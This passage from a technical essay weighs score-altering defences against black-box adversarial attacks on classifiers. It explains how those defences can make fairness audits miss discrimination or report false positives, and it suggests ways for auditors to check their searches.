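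Defenders reply that raising the number of queries is valuable in itself. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks using scores can succeed within dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands, and that real services have to return confidence scores. Dashtbani and colleagues add that an attacker who sends many more queries is easier to detect. Raising the number of queries does help where a service limits or monitors its users. The expense alone is a weak deterrent, because even 10,000 queries would cost only $24 at the image-moderation price given earlier.

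The gap between score-based and label-only attacks has also narrowed since 2022. The label-only DPAttack fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on nearly every photograph within 1,000 queries. GCD's tests on a ResNet-50 used the same limits on queries and on the size of the change to the image. Because GCD does not change labels, it would not have affected DPAttack.

### Failed searches in audits

An auditor who tests a service through its public interface receives the same altered scores as an attacker. Suppose a lender uses random scaling with m between 0.5 and 10. An applicant with a true score of 0.60 could receive anything from 0.55 to 0.98. If raising an attribute by one step changes the true score by 0.05, the auditor can learn almost nothing about its effect from a single forward difference. A search like MAFT's would move in nearly random directions and might find few discriminatory instances,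 even if there were many.

Such a result is not evidence that the model is fair, just as a failed attack based on bad gradient estimates is not evidence that the model is robust. The instances the search does find are still valid if the defence preserves labels, because the auditor confirms each one by comparing two labels.

Noise that can change labels also creates false positives. Suppose the bank adds independent noise with s = 0.01 to both class probabilities and returns the label of the larger one. An applicant whose larger probability is 0.51 before noise then gets the wrong label about 8% of the time, so two identical applications receive different decisions about 15% of the time. An auditor who changed only the applicant's gender between the two queries could mistake such a difference for discrimination. Repeating both queries would show whether the difference persists.

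Auditors can also check whether a search can find faults. If the operator cooperates, they can run it on a model with known faults behind the same defence. A search that misses those faults cannot be relied on to show that another model has none. Auditors can also compare a score-based search with a label-only search. Scores include all the information in the label, so if the score-based search finds less with the same number of queries, the problem is in the search or the scores. The most direct remedy is for the operator to give auditors the unaltered scores or access to the true gradient.
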